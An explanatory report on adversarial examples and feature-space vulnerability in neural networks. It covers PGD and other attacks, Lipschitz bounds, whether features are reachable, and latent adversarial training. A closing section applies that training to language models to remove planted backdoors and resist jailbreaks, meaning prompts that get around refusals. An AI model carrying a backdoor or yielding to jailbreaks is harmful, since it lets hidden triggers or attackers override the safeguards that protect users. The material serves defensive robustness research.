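# Vulnerability of neural networks in feature space

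## Feature maps and adversarial examples

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "ostrich" or "truck". Between the pixels and the label, the network computes several layers of intermediate numbers. In networks built for images, these numbers form grids called feature maps. Someone who knows the network can make it return the wrong label by altering a picture too slightly for people to notice. The alteration affects the label by changing the feature maps. A network is vulnerable in feature space when a small change to the intermediate numbers is enough to change the label.

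### From pixels to feature maps

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) works with a picture six pixels high and eight wide. White pixels have the value 1 and black pixels the value 0, and a black band four columns wide runs down the middle, so every row reads

1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1

A filter (or kernel) is a small grid of weights. The one in the textbook is a single pixel high and two wide: [1, −1]. To apply it, lay it over two neighbouring pixels, multiply each pixel by the weight on top of it, add the products and write down the sum. Then slide the filter one pixel to the right and do the same again. Over two white pixels the sum is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0. Where white gives way to black it is 1×1 + 0×(−1) = 1, and where black gives way to white it is −1. The row becomes

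0, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, 0

with seven numbers, because the filter fits in seven places. This sliding operation is what the field calls a convolution (strictly it is a cross-correlation, but the difference stops mattering once training sets the weights).

Many networks then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The row becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. Together, the six rows form one feature map, a 6×7 grid that is zero everywhere except for a column of ones at the left border of the band. ReLU removes the right border from this map, but a second filter, [−1, 1], produces a map that is zero except at the right border.

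Each map is one *channel*, and each number in it is the *activation* of one unit. All the channels computed from the same input make up a *layer*, so this toy layer has two channels and 84 activations. The filters can be learned instead of designed by hand. In the textbook's example, ten rounds of training change random weights to [1.05, −0.92], close to the hand-made filter.

Real layers usually have several input channels and many filters. A colour picture has three channels (red, green, blue), and a filter has one slice of weights for each. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe how the slices' results are added, position by position, into a single map. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 pixels square and three channels deep. The next layer takes those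 96 maps as its input, and each later layer takes the output of the layer before it. A unit in a deep layer therefore depends on a much wider patch of the picture than a unit in the first layer.

Feature maps are so named because, as *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) puts it, a high value typically indicates the presence of a feature that the filter has learned to recognise. Filters in early layers recognise edges, and those in later layers recognise textures and then parts of objects. But a high activation guarantees only that a weighted sum was large, and a pattern that looks nothing like an edge or a dog's ear may produce the same sum.

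### Cutting the network in two

The last layer of a classifier returns one number per class, the *logit*, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. Each logit is the dot product of that class's weight vector and the activations in the layer below. ResNet-18, a common network, computes 1,000 logits from only 512 activations (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

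The activations of one layer, written as a list, form a vector. The space of all such vectors is the layer's *feature space*. The toy layer's feature space has 84 dimensions, and each picture maps to one point in it.

A network is a chain of functions, each layer working on the output of the one before, which is how Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it down. The chain can be cut after any layer. Call the part before the cut the *head*, h, and the part after it the *tail*, g. Then

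f(x) = g(h(x))

where x is the picture, h(x) its feature vector and f(x) the answer. (Many papers, including the one by Stevinson and colleagues, use "classification head" for the last layer, which in this notation belongs to the tail.)

The cut separates two kinds of intervention. Someone who edits the picture can influence the tail g only through h, while someone with access to the running network can overwrite the activations and feed g any vector, including one that no picture produces. For example, one filter in the toy layer is the negative of the other, so no picture can make both maps positive at the same position, but a tail would still compute an output for a vector in which they are.

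### What counts as an adversarial example

Let x be a picture with true class y, which the network labels correctly. A changed picture x′ = x + δ is an *adversarial example* if three conditions hold:

- f(x′) ≠ y, so the network errs;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within a set limit;
- the true class of x′ is still y.

In a *targeted* attack the first condition is stricter, and the answer has to be one particular wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand.

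The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Two norms dominate the literature:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 norm measures straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single value. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images, consists of 3,072 numbers. The usual L-infinity limit is 8/255, so each number may change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. If they all change by that much, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. The usual L2 limit is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single number by half its full range or all of them by just over two steps each. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, ranks networks under both limits. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models there for the L-infinity limit and 20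 for L2.

The *perturbation budget* is the limit on a perturbation's size, together with the norm and the space used to measure it. The budget has to specify the space because a norm can measure changes to activations as well as changes to pixels, and a change of 0.5 in one space is not comparable to a change of 0.5 in the other.

The third condition, that the true class stays the same, is the only one researchers can't compute. In practice they keep ε small and assume that it holds. This assumption fails when ε is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that if every pixel may move by more than half the range, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. No classifier could classify that square correctly, so an error on it doesn't measure the classifier's quality.

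### Where the discovery came from

People had been fooling spam filters and similar systems for years before deep learning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks could be fooled too, and coined the term "adversarial examples". They took pictures that AlexNet labelled correctly and searched for the smallest L2 change that would produce a label of their choosing. Changes that a person could hardly see made AlexNet label a varied set of pictures as ostriches. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with different architectures or training data.

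Chance does not explain why adversarial changes fool neural networks. In a test on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple reason. A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker raises the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowers those with negative weights by ε, each change increases the sum. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the sum grows by ε × m × n. A unit in AlexNet's first layer has 3 × 11 × 11 = 363 inputs. If its weights averaged 0.1 in size, changing each input by 8/255 in this way would raise its activation by about 1.1. Random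 noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel.

They used the same reasoning to derive a fast attack, the *fast gradient sign method*. It relies on the network's *loss*, a number that is low when the network gives the true class a high probability and high when it doesn't. Training adjusts the weights to lower this number. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with a large ε of 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

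### Projected gradient descent

Taking a single big step assumes that the loss rises linearly all the way to the edge of the budget. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the direction at each one. For an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the original picture x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how much the loss would rise or fall if each pixel value went up a little. One backward pass through the network gives this for all pixels at once.
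3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Project: put any value that has left the permitted range back at the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times.

In one line, with Π for the projection and L for the loss:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

With ε = 8 and α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, a pixel whose original value is 100 may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and its gradient stays positive, the first step takes it to 107 and the second to 109, and the projection then brings it back to 108. It remains there unless the gradient changes sign. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) also includes the limits of a valid image in the clipping rule, so a pixel whose original value is 250 cannot go above 255. For an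 L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the perturbation δ back to length ε whenever it gets too long.

The loss surface of a deep network is uneven, so PGD could get stuck in poor local maxima. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better.

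That is evidence about typical cases, and a failed PGD run does not prove that there are no adversarial examples. Some defences only make the gradient useless (*gradient masking*) and leave the adversarial examples in place. Evaluators therefore now rely on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which works without gradients. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts that Croce and Hein, who assembled AutoAttack, ran it on more than 50 defended models and found that the robustness of many had been overstated by over ten percentage points. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

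### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a contest between two optimisations:

minimise over the weights θ: the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of training images, the trainer handles the inner part, which is the attacker's problem, by running PGD against the current network. The trainer then handles the outer part by updating the weights on the altered images, keeping their original labels. PGD starts afresh on the next batch, against the updated network. With seven PGD steps, each weight update needs about eight passes through the network and back instead of one.

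The strength of the inner attack matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and one-step adversarial examples, which reduced the error on one-step examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets a network can overfit to one-step examples and have no resistance to PGD. Training with PGD worked better. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, their network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% of images under a 20-step PGD attack. It was less accurate on clean images than the same architecture with ordinary training, which reached 95.2%. Later models have improved well beyond these 2017 figures, but PGD training is still the reference point.

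In adversarial training, the attacker changes the input pixels and observes the loss at the output, while the trainer updates all the weights, in both the head and the tail of the network. An accuracy such as 45.8% doesn't show which layer caused the errors on the other images.

For each layer of AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The bounds run from 2.75 in the first layer to 11 in the fifth, and their product over eight layers would allow a change to grow by a factor of several hundred thousand. They stress, however, that a high upper bound does not mean adversarial examples exist. In their training experiments, adversarial examples computed for the activations of the upper layers seemed more useful than those computed for pixels. Using another kind of unit, Goodfellow and colleagues found instead that the network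 made its activations so large that the added changes had little effect, and that perturbing the pixels usually worked better.

More than a decade after adversarial examples were discovered, Stevinson and colleagues still describe the mechanism behind them as poorly understood. Two open questions are where in the network the weakness lies and how to make it visible.

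## What it means to be vulnerable in feature space

A network can be vulnerable in feature space because its tail changes its output too readily, because its head magnifies small differences between images, or because its head discards differences that matter. Researchers measure these weaknesses in different ways, and a network may have one without the others.

### Three properties

Cut a classifier at some layer, so that f(x) = g(h(x)), and take a picture x that it labels correctly.

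- The tail is *fragile* at x if adding some small vector v to the features changes the answer: g(h(x) + v) ≠ g(h(x)).
- The head is *expansive* at x if some small change δ to the picture changes the features a lot: ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ is large compared with ‖δ‖.
- The head *merges* x with another picture x′ if the two look different but h(x) and h(x′) are equal or nearly equal. Such a pair is a feature collision.

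Testing for a fragile tail requires only one picture and access to the running network. Testing for an expansive head requires multiple pictures but not the network's answer. In a collision, the head maps two pictures, which may be far apart, to the same vector. This matters when their true classes differ, because the tail gives both the same answer and must misclassify at least one of them.

In *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models*, Lee and Vijayan (2023) assume that a network needs to map many inputs to each internal code, since a network with a separate code for every input would only memorise. They also found tentative evidence that the early layers of two common networks compress images into a smaller space, where a small shift could move one image's features into another class's region.

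### How the head and the tail combine

A network with two inputs is enough to show how a fragile tail and an expansive head interact. Let the head shrink the second input to a tenth, and let the tail compute a score s:

h = (x₁, 0.1 x₂)

s = h₁ + 10 h₂ = x₁ + x₂

The network outputs "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative. At x = (1.5, 0), the score is 1.5, so the output is "A".

The shortest way to bring a weighted sum down to zero is to move in the direction opposite its weight vector, and the distance is the sum divided by the vector's length. Here the sum is 1.5. In feature space the weights are (1, 10), with length √101 ≈ 10.05, so the distance is 1.5 / 10.05 ≈ 0.149. In input space the weights are (1, 1), with length √2, so the distance is 1.5 / √2 ≈ 1.06. Someone who can edit the features therefore needs a change about a seventh as long as someone who can edit the inputs.

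The chain rule of calculus connects the two figures. A function's Jacobian, J, is the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. For a chain of two functions, the Jacobians multiply:

J_f(x) = J_g(h(x)) · J_h(x)

From here on, f and g stand for the scores, because labels change in jumps and have no useful rate of change. In the example, the tail's rates are 1 and 10 and the head's are 1 and 0.1, so both products are 1. The tail is ten times as sensitive to h₂ as to h₁, but the head shrinks x₂ tenfold, so the two effects cancel.

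The chain rule covers very small changes. For changes of any size, the usual tool is the *Lipschitz constant*, the smallest number L for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs. It is the function's steepest rate of change anywhere. If L_h and L_g are the constants of the head and the tail, then

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L_g ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ≤ L_g L_h ‖δ‖

and therefore L_f ≤ L_g × L_h. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, cut their networks in this way and point out that the inference runs in one direction only. If both parts are stable, so is the whole network, but a stable network may contain an unstable part.

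The two-input network is an example. Its head has a constant of 1 and its tail 10.05, so the product bound is 10.05, while the whole network's true constant is √2 ≈ 1.41. The bound is about seven times too high because the head passes x₁ on at full strength, while the tail is most sensitive to a different direction, h₂. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) states that such a product is tight only when the layers' derivatives are aligned.

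### Why a loose bound proves little

The same argument works for any number of layers. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so a layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector (the *spectral norm*). The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this to derive the standard bound for a whole network, the product of its layers' spectral norms. This bound takes little computation, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular one for large networks, but warns that it can be far too conservative, partly because it doesn't use the specific shape of ReLU.

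*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) measures how conservative the upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant gets. Computing the exact constant is intractable in general, so the paper compares an upper bound, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, with a lower bound, the steepest slope found at any training example. For a small classifier trained on points in a square, the lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound was 389.1, while the steepest slope found by checking a million points was 144.2. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, the two bounds were about 40 orders of magnitude apart, and the upper bound was around 10²⁷ even before training.

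They argue that the true steepness near realistic pictures is close to the lower bound. In ResNet-18, they took the thousand pictures with the steepest slopes and blended them with one another, and the slopes at the blends rose by less than a factor of two. There could still be a much steeper spot somewhere else, but this result makes the upper bound a poor description of how the network behaves on pictures.

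A small bound on a network's Lipschitz constant guarantees that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance, as Szegedy and colleagues noted. If the gap between the two highest logits is m and the constant is at most L, no input change shorter than m / (√2 L) can reverse their order. With a gap of 10, AlexNet's product of spectral norms, almost 800,000, excludes only changes shorter than about 0.00001, which is far below one brightness step. The guarantee becomes useful if training keeps the bound small from the start, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) builds the product of spectral norms into its method for this purpose. This works for L2 budgets, but the paper reports that the equivalent bound for L-infinity is loose.

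A large Lipschitz constant for the tail alone, like a large product of the constants over all the layers, is not evidence of a weakness, because there may be no image that moves the features in the direction to which the tail is sensitive.

### From a feature change to an adversarial example

The argument that leads from a fragile tail to an adversarial example has two premises:

1. Some small feature change v makes the tail answer wrongly: g(h(x) + v) ≠ y.
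2. Some permitted input x + δ produces that change: h(x + δ) = h(x) + v.

It follows that f(x + δ) = g(h(x + δ)) = g(h(x) + v) ≠ y, so x + δ is an adversarial example.

"Permitted" means that δ is within the perturbation budget and that the true class is still y. Without the second premise, nothing follows about inputs, however small v is. In the two-input network, the smallest feature change that changes the answer is v = (−0.015, −0.149). To produce it, an attacker has to change the inputs by (−0.015, −1.49). Suppose the budget is an L2 distance of 1. The reachable features then form a narrow ellipse that extends 1 unit either way along h₁ but only 0.1 along h₂, and v lies outside it. The nearest input with a different answer is 1.06 away, so the network has no adversarial example within the budget, even though a feature change of size 0.149 is enough to change the tail's answer.

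A network can be vulnerable even if an attacker can't reach one particular v. With a budget of 1.2, v is still out of reach, but the attacker can lower both inputs by slightly more than 0.75 and get the answer B. That moves the features by about (−0.75, −0.075), a change five times as long as v. The attack that changes the features least is therefore different from the attack that changes the inputs least. The network is vulnerable if any reachable features fall in the region where the tail errs, and testing one vector checks only one point of that region.

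The requirement about the true class can also fail. Suppose the correct answer is A whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive. Then every input change that flips the network's answer also flips the correct answer, so there is no adversarial example at any budget, although the tail is as fragile as before. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work this out for linear classifiers in general. They call an attack *consistent* if it leaves the true score unchanged, which is stricter than keeping the true class. Under an L2 budget ε, a consistent attack exists only if ε is at least the absolute value of the model's score divided by the length of the part of its weight vector perpendicular to the true weights. A model whose weights point the same way as the true ones has no such part, so no consistent attack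 exists at any budget.

### Which features are reachable

Most feature vectors in a typical layer are unreachable. A ReLU layer never outputs negative numbers, so no input can produce a feature vector with a negative entry. A layer may also have more activations than inputs. The toy layer in the previous section computed 84 activations from 48 pixels, so its outputs can't fill the 84-dimensional feature space.

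Proving that a given vector is unreachable is harder, but sometimes possible. One method replaces the problem with an easier one that keeps every original solution and may add others. If the easier problem has no solution, neither does the original. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports such a case in a small ReLU network. The easier problem had no solution when the features had to be within 0.07 of a target, so no input could bring them that close.

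Researchers more often search for an input. The attack by Kumari and colleagues first finds a feature change that flips the tail's prediction. To try to satisfy the second premise, it then adjusts the picture to bring its features as close as possible to the changed ones. If they get close enough, the result is an ordinary adversarial example that anyone can check by feeding the picture to the network. If they don't, the search may have been too weak, or there may have been no such picture to find.

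A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and adding a vector to the model's hidden activations is called *activation steering*. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under practical assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces the steered activations. A model accepts only a countable set of prompts, so the reachable activations are isolated points, and shifting one of them by a steering vector has zero probability of landing exactly on another. They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small open models, which worked for natural activations but failed at the first token for steered ones.

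Their theorem covers only prompts whose activations exactly match the steered ones, which limits its implications for safety. A prompt whose activations came close might lead to the same behaviour, but they leave close matches to future work. Exact matches may also be more common for images than for prompts, because researchers usually treat pixel values as continuous, while prompts consist of discrete tokens.

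A result from the previous year seems at first to contradict theirs. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved that many building blocks of modern networks are almost always *surjective*, meaning that for all weight settings except a set of measure zero, every possible output vector has some input that produces it. One such block computes g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x, where layer normalisation (LN) rescales a vector to a standard size before f works on it. An input x produces a target y if x = y − f(LN(x)). Because f receives only vectors of limited size, its output is bounded, and real implementations add a small constant that keeps LN continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that such an x exists. Plain two-layer ReLU networks, however, are not almost always surjective.

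The two results are compatible because they concern different sets of inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab let the input be any vector of real numbers, of any size, whereas Mishra and colleagues allow only vectors that come from actual prompts. Neither result includes a perturbation budget, so an input that produces the target features might be far from x. Jiang and Haghtalab also stress that the existence of such an input doesn't mean anyone can feasibly compute it.

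### The same network with different distances

The figure of 0.149 depends on how the head represents the inputs, even when the network's answers stay the same. If the head of the same two-input network passes the inputs on unchanged, with h = (x₁, x₂) and s = h₁ + h₂, the score is still x₁ + x₂, so the network gives every input the same answer as before. But the smallest change in feature space that flips the answer is now 1.06. A third version, which multiplies both inputs by 10 in the head and compensates in the tail, raises it to 10.6.

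| Head | Tail's score | L_h | L_g | Flip in feature space | Flip in input space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x₁, 0.1 x₂) | h₁ + 10 h₂ | 1 | 10.05 | 0.149 | 1.06 |
| (x₁, x₂) | h₁ + h₂ | 1 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| (10 x₁, 10 x₂) | 0.1 h₁ + 0.1 h₂ | 10 | 0.141 | 10.6 | 1.06 |

The three networks compute the same function, but the first has a fragile tail and the last has an expansive head. A researcher who compared raw feature-space distances would conclude that the last is seventy times more robust than the first.

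The same trick works in real networks because ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z) for any positive α. Multiplying one layer's weights and biases by α and dividing the next layer's weights by α changes the activations in between but not the network's output. Since ReLU acts on each unit separately, one can also rescale a single channel this way. The problem is well known from the debate over whether networks generalise better when the loss is flat around their final weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that reparametrising a network can make the same solution look arbitrarily flat or sharp. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as a desirable but insufficient property of a measure, since one can rewrite a network in other ways without changing its function.

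### Choosing a unit

A feature-space distance therefore needs a unit, and a reason for choosing it. There are three main candidates.

*Natural variation* compares a change in each activation with how much that activation varies across ordinary pictures. If x₁ and x₂ both have a standard deviation of 1 in the data, then h₂ has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first version of the network. Dividing each activation's change by its standard deviation removes the arbitrary scale and gives a flipping distance of 1.06 in all three versions. However, this unit ignores how activations vary together. If two channels always rise and fall together on real pictures, changing only one of them by one standard deviation would be far stranger than a change of that size usually is.

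*Displacement by real attacks* compares a change with how far adversarial examples move the features. Kumari and colleagues set the budget at each layer in proportion to the average L-infinity distance between the features of clean images and those of their adversarial versions. This bases the budget on feature changes that actual inputs have produced, and it corrects for rescaling a whole layer but not a single channel. In the first version of the toy network, the shortest successful attack changes h₁ by 0.75 and h₂ by 0.075. An L-infinity budget of 0.75 lets both change by 0.75, but changing h₂ that much would require changing x₂ by 7.5, ten times as much as the attack did. Most of the directions the budget allows may therefore not come from real attacks, even though its size does.

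Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020), in *D2B*, wanted an attack that alters pictures while keeping internal activations within bounds, and call a uniform bound across all activations "meaningless". They first let each activation move by a fixed fraction of its observed range, but the resulting pictures looked unnatural. At 10%, a unit that ranges from 0 to 1,000 and currently stands at 500 could move between 400 and 600. They then used quantiles, letting each activation move past a fixed share of its values on the training pictures. For a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a rise from 0 to 0.5 passes 19% of the training values, whereas a rise from 3 to 3.5 passes about 0.1%. Quantile bounds therefore allow larger changes in the tails, where values are rare, on the hypothesis that the network is insensitive to differences among extreme values.

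A value's quantile stays the same under any rescaling that preserves order, but it depends on where in the layer the value is measured. If a unit's weighted sum rises from −5 to −0.1, its output after ReLU stays at zero, so a bound on that output can miss large changes to the picture. Xu and colleagues got more natural-looking pictures by measuring just before ReLU, where the distribution of values was roughly bell-shaped.

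Standard deviations or quantiles are safer for comparing two networks, because rescaling a channel doesn't affect them. Displacement is better for judging whether attacks on inputs can produce feature changes as large as the budget. None of these three measures can establish whether a permitted input produces a given feature vector, so a feature-space distance is most informative when reported with the input-space distance for the same network.

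### Other meanings of "feature space"

Papers also use "feature space" and "latent space" for things other than the activations of the network under test. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, defines latent-space attacks broadly as attacks on the intermediate representations or embeddings that models build. Three further uses are easy to confuse with the one in this section.

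A generator is a network that produces images from internal codes, and these codes make up its latent space. Every code produces an image, so the classifier can be run on the result of any edit to a code. But a small change to a code may change many pixels by a lot, or turn the object into something else and so change its true class.

In malware detection and work on tabular data, "features" are usually quantities that people chose beforehand, such as a file's size, the system functions a program calls or a loan applicant's income. Because these features are the model's inputs, changing them is an input-space attack in this report's terms. For malware, the question of reachability concerns the earlier step from program to features, namely whether any working program has the altered values.

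Statisticians use "latent variables" to mean unobserved quantities that they assume generated the data. In one of the models that Vilucchio and colleagues analyse, the classifier receives only transformed versions of these variables, and none of its layers has to contain the variables themselves.

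## Small changes to hidden features that change the answer

Adversarial training makes a whole network more resistant to small changes in its input pixels. It doesn't require the tail, meaning the layers after a given point, to resist small changes in the activations it receives, and often it doesn't. Kumari and colleagues cut PGD-trained networks at a series of layers and attacked the activations at each cut. On all their data sets, the tails were less accurate under attack than the full networks.

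How much a small change to hidden features matters depends on who can make it. An attacker without access to the running network has to cause the change through the input image, either by altering the pixels slightly or by altering them a lot in a way that still looks natural.

### Attacking the tail directly

The attack runs PGD on hidden features instead of pixels. The researchers pass a picture through the head once and record its features. They then change those features with PGD, keeping every activation within ε of its recorded value. They don't use the head again, so the changed features may not be ones that any picture can produce.

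As described in the previous section, they set ε at each layer in proportion to how far pixel attacks move its most affected activation, on average. This matches the size of real feature changes but not their direction, which makes a large difference in a wide layer. Suppose a layer has 1,000 activations, and a typical pixel attack changes one of them by 2 and the others by 0.1 each. With a budget of 2, an attacker at this layer may change all 1,000 by 2. The pixel attack moves the features a straight-line distance of √(2² + 999 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.7, while the budget allows 2 × √1000 ≈ 63. The hidden-layer attack can be far stronger than the pixel attack that set its budget, so a tail that fails under it may be failing on unreachable features.

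The tails' accuracy under attack generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then rose again over the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues call the late rise peculiar. It may occur because a short tail has fewer layers to magnify a change. But each layer also has its own budget, so the curve reflects both how fragile each tail is and how large its budget is.

They also estimated how steep each tail is near the test pictures by adding noise to the features and measuring how far the output moved. The adversarially trained network as a whole was less steep than an ordinary one, but its tails showed no such pattern. Because random changes mostly cancel out, the steepest direction may be much steeper than these estimates.

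### Latent adversarial training

If the tail is the weak part, one can train it on perturbed features. Kumari and colleagues call this *latent adversarial training*. They start from a network that has already had PGD training and fine-tune it for a few more passes through the data. For each batch, the trainer

1. computes adversarial pictures with PGD and the loss on them;
2. passes the clean pictures through the head to a chosen layer m;
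3. sets the budget at that layer from the displacement that the adversarial pictures cause;
4. runs PGD on the features within that budget, and computes the tail's loss on the result;
5. updates the weights to lower ω × (pixel loss) + (1 − ω) × (feature loss).

The best ω on CIFAR-10 was 0.2, which puts most of the weight on the feature loss. One control continued ordinary adversarial training for the same amount of time, and a second replaced the adversarial feature changes with random Gaussian noise. The table gives the whole network's accuracy under a PGD attack on the input pixels. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine.

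| Data set | More PGD training | Noise in the features | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 46.99% | 53.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 22.44% | 27.03% |
| SVHN | 54.58% | 54.69% | 60.23% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 18.81% | 22.00% |
| MNIST | 93.75% | 93.59% | 94.21% |

In the control, adding noise to the features had no effect on CIFAR-10, so the gain of almost seven points came from disturbing them in harmful directions. A weaker feature attack helped less, with accuracy reaching only 48.83% when a single gradient step replaced PGD. The table reports the best layer for each data set, which slightly overstates the method's benefit, but choosing one of four layers at random at every step still gave 53.50% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean pictures rose from 87.27% to 87.80% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 91.83% to 89.86% on Restricted ImageNet.

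These 2019 figures predate AutoAttack. CIFAR-10 accuracy was still 53.04% under 100 steps of PGD, and the network also remained more accurate than its baseline under attacks that don't use its gradients. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the absolute number could still be too high. The best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench have since passed 70% under AutoAttack with the same 8/255 limit. The figures are now useful mainly for comparing training methods on one network.

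A cheaper version came from Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*. To compute the gradient at the pixels, a network has to compute the gradients at every hidden layer on the way, so a trainer can perturb several layers at once for almost no extra cost. Their method takes one signed step of size η at each chosen layer. As in the fast gradient sign method, every entry of the change δ to the features h pushes the loss L up, so to a first approximation

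L(h + δ) ≈ L(h) + η × (sum of the absolute gradient entries)

With a gradient of (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and η = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.08. Training on the perturbed features is therefore roughly ordinary training plus a penalty on the tail's sensitivity.

The penalty also makes the loss closer to linear. This helps because one-step adversarial training relies on linearity and is prone to *catastrophic overfitting*, in which a network suddenly loses its resistance to PGD within one pass through the data. Park and Lee perturbed the input and two hidden layers of a wide residual network and tested it with 50-step PGD and AutoAttack. They report higher robust accuracy than most other fast methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and results comparable to full PGD training. They used a step of 8/255 at all three layers, although this size, which equals eight brightness levels at the input,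 has no fixed meaning at a hidden layer.

### The same defence in language models

Researchers have since applied latent adversarial training to language models. During fine-tuning, they adversarially perturb the model's hidden activations and train it to behave well anyway, so they don't need to find the prompts that would cause bad behaviour. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the method to remove backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training) and to make models resist kinds of attack absent from training. Across image classification, text classification and text generation, it usually did better than ordinary adversarial training on both new attacks and clean data.

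In earlier work, the attacker only tried to make good behaviour less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker a specific goal, such as making the model comply with a harmful request. Models trained this way resisted jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) better than a strong baseline trained on attack prompts, and their training took a small fraction of the computation. The method also improved the removal of backdoors and unwanted knowledge. Some of the activations used in this training probably don't correspond to any prompt, but a defence can be useful even if it also covers activations an attacker can't produce.

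### Reaching the tail with small pixel changes

For image classifiers, researchers can test directly whether an attack on the tail can be reproduced with an actual picture. The *Latent Attack* of Kumari and colleagues alternates between the two searches from the previous section. It first searches for a target feature vector that the tail misclassifies, then for a permitted picture that comes close to producing that vector. Each round starts from the previous round's picture.

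The Latent Attack reduced the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 47.46%, compared with 47.41% for ten steps of ordinary PGD, a difference of five of the 10,000 test pictures. On CIFAR-100 the Latent Attack was slightly stronger, leaving an accuracy of 22.87% compared with 23.01%. On MNIST it was stronger than even 100-step PGD, leaving 90.78% compared with 92.52%.

Some hidden-layer attacks clearly lead to permitted pictures. The network mislabels about 13% of the CIFAR-10 pictures without any attack, and the Latent Attack found adversarial examples for roughly another 40%. It may not have reached its targets, though, because accuracy measures only whether the labels are right, and a picture whose features miss the target can still land elsewhere in the region where the tail gives a wrong label.

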